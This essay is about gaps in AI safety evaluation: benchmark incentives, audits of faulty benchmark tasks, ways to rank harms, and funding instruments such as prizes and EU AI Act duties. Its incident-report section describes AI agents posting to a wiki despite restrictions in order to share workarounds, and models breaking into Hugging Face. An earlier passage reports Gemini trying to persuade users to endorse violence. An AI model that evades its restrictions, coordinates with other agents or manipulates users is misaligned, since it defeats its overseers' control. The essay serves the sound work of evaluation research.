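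Dave and colleagues compared a world in which all test questions are public with one in which they are all private. Keeping them private narrowed the difference between score and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, is supposed to reward mainly medical knowledge. In the simulation, the private version gives less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning. The companies have developed reasoning further because the benchmarks as a group reward it more, so their scores go up without customers being better served.

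Much of this follows from what the researchers put in:

- They gave reasoning and coding more weight in the benchmarks than customers need, so some mismatch between scores and satisfaction was there from the start.
- They assumed that a private test rewards a different mix of abilities from its public counterpart. When they kept the mix the same and changed only the reporting, each benchmark's difference widened in 40% to 70% of runs, so the consistent pattern disappeared.
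- They decided what customers need. Judged only by customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results flip.

In a version run entirely by fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently rather than from companies changing what they developed. But applying the public and private scoring to the companies' starting abilities predicts the wrong direction for three benchmarks, so the full pattern appears only after the companies have spent months following the scores. Dave and colleagues present these results as a source of hypotheses and say they don't predict any real market.

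The simulation's main limitation for gap maps is that its 13 benchmarks arrive in a fixed order, so nobody in the experiments can decide that a test isn't worth building. It is therefore more useful for thinking about how an uneven set of tests distorts companies' priorities than about why the set is uneven.

### Gaps that close quickly, and gaps that money can't close

The market may fill gaps once they matter to customers, and there is decent evidence for this. Tests of organizational conditions and of audio input have both multiplied recently, and Snorkel increased its grants tenfold in eight months. A gap that a reviewer finds may be closed before the review is published.

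Falling prices also help. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that a capability soon becomes much cheaper to use after it appears in the most advanced models. Running today's test on a model as capable as today's will therefore cost less in a year or two. But thorough testing of the newest capabilities remains expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year.

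Publicity can lead a developer to close a gap even when doing so has little commercial value. The research organization FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it has a reason to present the work as a success. It also says that no other major developer formally tracks manipulation in its published safety framework, so the gap has closed only partly.

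Other gaps, such as tacit skill, would remain even if everybody had perfect incentives, because nobody knows how to build a good test for them. We can better distinguish the two explanations by looking at cases where only one can apply.

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **High commercial value** | Fixing bugs: many tests | Getting better at a job over months: few tests |
| **Low commercial value** | Electricity used in training: developers rarely publish it | Changes in people's beliefs over years: few studies |

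Developers used to report electricity use more often, so difficulty can't explain why they report it less now, but incentives probably can. An assistant that keeps learning on the job would be worth a lot of money, so a lack of commercial interest can't explain why so few tests measure this ability.

Slow changes in beliefs are hard to measure and of little commercial value, and either could explain why this gap stays open. Extra money would help if researchers had a workable design and lacked only the budget to follow people for several years. It would help much less if everyone in the comparison group started using AI before the study ended.

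## Deciding which gaps to close and how

Suppose a charity has $300,000 to make chatbots safer for teenagers, and a gap map with eleven empty cells. The money will probably pay for one good project. Before choosing it, the charity should check the map, rank the gaps, and ask whether a new test is the right way to close the top-ranked gap.

### Confirm that the gap is real

The charity should first search again for existing tests on each topic it is seriously considering, and ask four or five specialists whether they know of any. If there is a one-in-five chance that a usable test already exists, and the extra work would find it half the time, the charity would save $30,000 on average.

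Some tests will have come out after the map was made. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 24 November the company launched a benchmark of 544 prompts that checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time.

Other tests will never appear in a public search. In a tender notice, the European Commission's *Belgija*, the EU's AI Office asks contractors for new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. One of the contractors, SecureBio, had already won a US government contract to develop evaluations of biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission and the US government may therefore have many tests for biological weapons even if that cell looks empty to the public.

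### Check that the filled cells contain working tests

A test can also be broken. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) describes how AI agents audited 168 benchmarks. One agent downloaded each benchmark and listed its tasks. Another, based on Claude Opus 4.7, read the instructions, software environment and grading rules for a sample of tasks. It had to imagine giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and judge whether most of them could reliably produce a passing answer.

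A task has a major fault if no amount of expertise would be enough to pass it. For example, the instructions might be "sort the records" when the grader accepts only one order, which isn't given in the instructions. A clear task is not faulty just because it is very hard.

The auditor makes a fair number of mistakes. People checked 56 of its reports of major faults and found 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. It also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had fixed independently, even though in this check it could also read records of models attempting the tasks.

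The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. Correcting for its false alarms alone would lower that figure to about 19%, and correcting for the faults it missed would raise it again. The reported rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety (42.2%).

The safety figure is less reliable than the total. The people who checked the 56 faults looked only at 12 leading benchmarks, so the auditor's error rate on safety tests is unknown. Three of the 22 safety benchmarks (BenchmarkCards, PrefCleanBench and SeCodePLT) account for about 30% of the faulty safety tasks, and without them the fault rate falls to about 34%. In each of the three, the auditor found faults in at least 88% of the tasks it read. Faults that widespread probably have a single cause, which could be bad design or a file that the first agent failed to download. That agent found only four tasks in Video-SafetyBench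 and one in SafeVideo, so it may well have missed some data.

Wang and colleagues have published their findings for each task, so the charity can look up the tests in a cell and read the reported faults. If most of the tasks in a cell's only test are broken, the cell counts as a gap. The audit left out speech, robots and anything that needs subjective grading, so somebody will have to do the whole check by hand for those.

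### Rank the gaps

Closing a gap deserves funding if the harm is severe, people are often exposed to it, and a test result would change what somebody does.

For exposure, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses. Prevalence is the share of real messages that contain such requests. The paper takes prevalence from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. If a model refuses 90% of requests for hate speech, and one message in 1,000 contains such a request, users get hate speech in response to about one message in 10,000.

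The paper works this out for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, but two of the four results in its main table do not follow from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate in the main table | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed from the main table | With the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
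| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The appendix gives a refusal rate of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, so the main table swapped the two rates along with their results. The printed table puts violence first by a factor of about ten, but correcting the swap puts sexual content first by about the same factor. Anyone who chose a project from the printed table would have started with the wrong category.

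The corrected rates don't change the formula's ranking of the four categories, but they do change the distances between them. The model fails on sexual content about nine times as often as on self-harm, but users would encounter sexual content failures about 1,000 times as often as self-harm failures.

An empty cell has no refusal rate because nobody has run the test, but the formula still gives an upper limit. A model can't fail on more than 100% of requests, so the rate of failures across all messages can't exceed the prevalence of those requests. In WildChat, that limit for self-harm is five messages in 10,000. The charity can rank its empty cells by these limits and revise the order when the first results come in.

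The formula leaves out severity. Many people would say that one bad answer about self-harm does more than 1,000 times as much damage as one piece of sexual content. If they are right, self-harm should come first after all.

The formula also treats every refusal as a success, although a teenager who mentions self-harm and gets a flat refusal may be worse off. People who want a forbidden answer may rephrase the request until they get one. WildChat's users are not a random sample of the public, let alone a sample of teenagers. Finally, the formula only works for harms that start with a request, which excludes an agent that deletes files by mistake or a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

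The paper deals with some of these problems in a second example, about American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies equally often (12.5%) in scenarios involving a suicide attempt. But the estimated burden of potential harm, which accounts for severity and number of users, was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of these teenagers use it and 3% use Claude. Several of the inputs are guesses, including how often teenagers ask for this kind of advice.

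Severity estimates should use the average loss, which can be far higher than the typical one. The paper puts a medium-sized platform's copyright liability at roughly $10,000 a year, based on a typical court award of $31,591. But a few awards run to millions. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread the paper reports, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the liability exceeds $100,000 a year.

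The charity also has to consider whether anyone would act on a result. Suppose gap A involves ten times as much harm as gap B, but a result on A has only a 2% chance of changing what a developer, regulator or school does, compared with 50% for B. Then testing B is worth 2.5 times as much (1 × 50% against 10 × 2%). The charity can estimate these chances by asking the people who would use the result what they would do if it were good or bad. If they would do the same thing in both cases, the charity should spend the money on a different gap.

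*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and that there is little guidance on inferring risk from capability. All of these rankings are therefore rough. A tenfold difference between two gaps is probably meaningful, but a 30% difference isn't.

### Choose an instrument

| What is missing | Suitable instrument | Example | Main weakness |
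|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison of many models on the same task | Benchmark | Answering easy questions correctly every time | Developers can train for it |
| A judgment that nobody can reduce to a rule | Expert exercise | Whether a reply to a worried teenager is any good | Slow, so it covers few cases |
| An effect on people | User trial | Loneliness after a month of daily use | Needs thousands of people to detect small effects |
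| Rare or unforeseen failures | Incident reports | An agent that gets around its restrictions | Reported cases are not typical |
| How often something happens | Usage data | The share of conversations about self-harm | Developers hold most of it |
| A fact that only the developer knows | Required disclosure | Electricity used in training | Somebody has to enforce it |

A new benchmark is the wrong fix for most of these rows. It is also the wrong fix when a good test exists but developers don't report the results, or when an existing task already triggers the behavior and only needs another check. The charity's own problem, bad replies to teenagers in distress, probably calls first for experts to grade a few hundred conversations. A benchmark could later build on their labels.

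Incident reports deserve more attention than they get, because they can reveal risks that nobody had listed. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes how outside researchers found 18,000 posts that AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had left on an obscure German wiki. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, which a benchmark builder would have been unlikely to anticipate.

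The researchers could find this case because the agents had left public traces. Finding other cases depends on what companies choose to reveal. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI has since said that it is working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents.

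Ziosi and colleagues warn that voluntary reports may reflect what gets public attention more than what is likely or severe. Counting reported incidents is therefore a poor way to estimate how often they happen. For failures without precedent, the paper describes methods from older industries, such as starting with a possible accident and working backward to its causes.

### Get the work done

**Prizes** are a quick way to close gaps. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to build missing evaluations of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The results came out on 1 June, and one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty.

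nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints that another winning entry was itself AI-generated. This is an opinion piece that relies on a forum thread, so the accusation may be unfair. Even so, judges who have only a few weeks can hardly establish that a benchmark measures what it claims to. A funder could hold back half of the prize until an independent team has checked the winning test.

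Humanity's First Exam comes with a smaller contest that offers $50,000 for tasks the leading models still fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but contestants will submit only the failures, so the results can't show how often models fail at everyday questions.

**Grants**, such as Snorkel AI's, allow more time, but whoever pays also chooses the subject.

**Government contracts** can pay for work that has no market. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes an AI Office tender worth €9,080,000 in six lots, or about €1.5 million per lot if the lots are equal. The winner of the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has three years to produce threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Another lot covers "sociotechnical" risks, which have had little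 testing. Technopolis Group announces in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it will develop evaluations for these risks. The new tools will be private, so other researchers can't use or correct them.

**Legal duties** put the cost of evaluation on developers. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: a company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is most likely to apply in areas where few people know how to test, which are also the areas that evaluations leave unmeasured. Paying to train evaluators in those areas would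 make the duty harder to avoid.

The Code also improves **access for outside testers** by entitling them to things like a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the version with the fewest safety measures. With ordinary access, a tester may learn only that the safeguards blocked a request, not what the model could do without them.

Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (2026, *The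 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is too early to tell whether any of this will lead to better tests. The duties concentrate on four severe risks, so they will do little for the charity's teenagers unless manipulation is involved.

**Shared repositories** are the best remedy when tests exist but the results are scattered. Every Eval Ever collects results, and Kaggle has a service where people can build, run and share evaluations (AI Engineer, 2026). But a repository won't produce a test that nobody has a reason to build.

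The easiest measure is for **benchmark authors to state what their benchmarks don't cover**. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34%) did so explicitly, although 94% acknowledged some kind of uncertainty. A general disclaimer that no test is complete isn't much help. A specific statement, such as "English only, single messages, no images, no users under 18", would take a minute to write, and the charity could see from it straight away that the test doesn't fill its gap. Reviewers would also have less to guess when they code the paper. Conferences could require such a statement with every benchmark paper.
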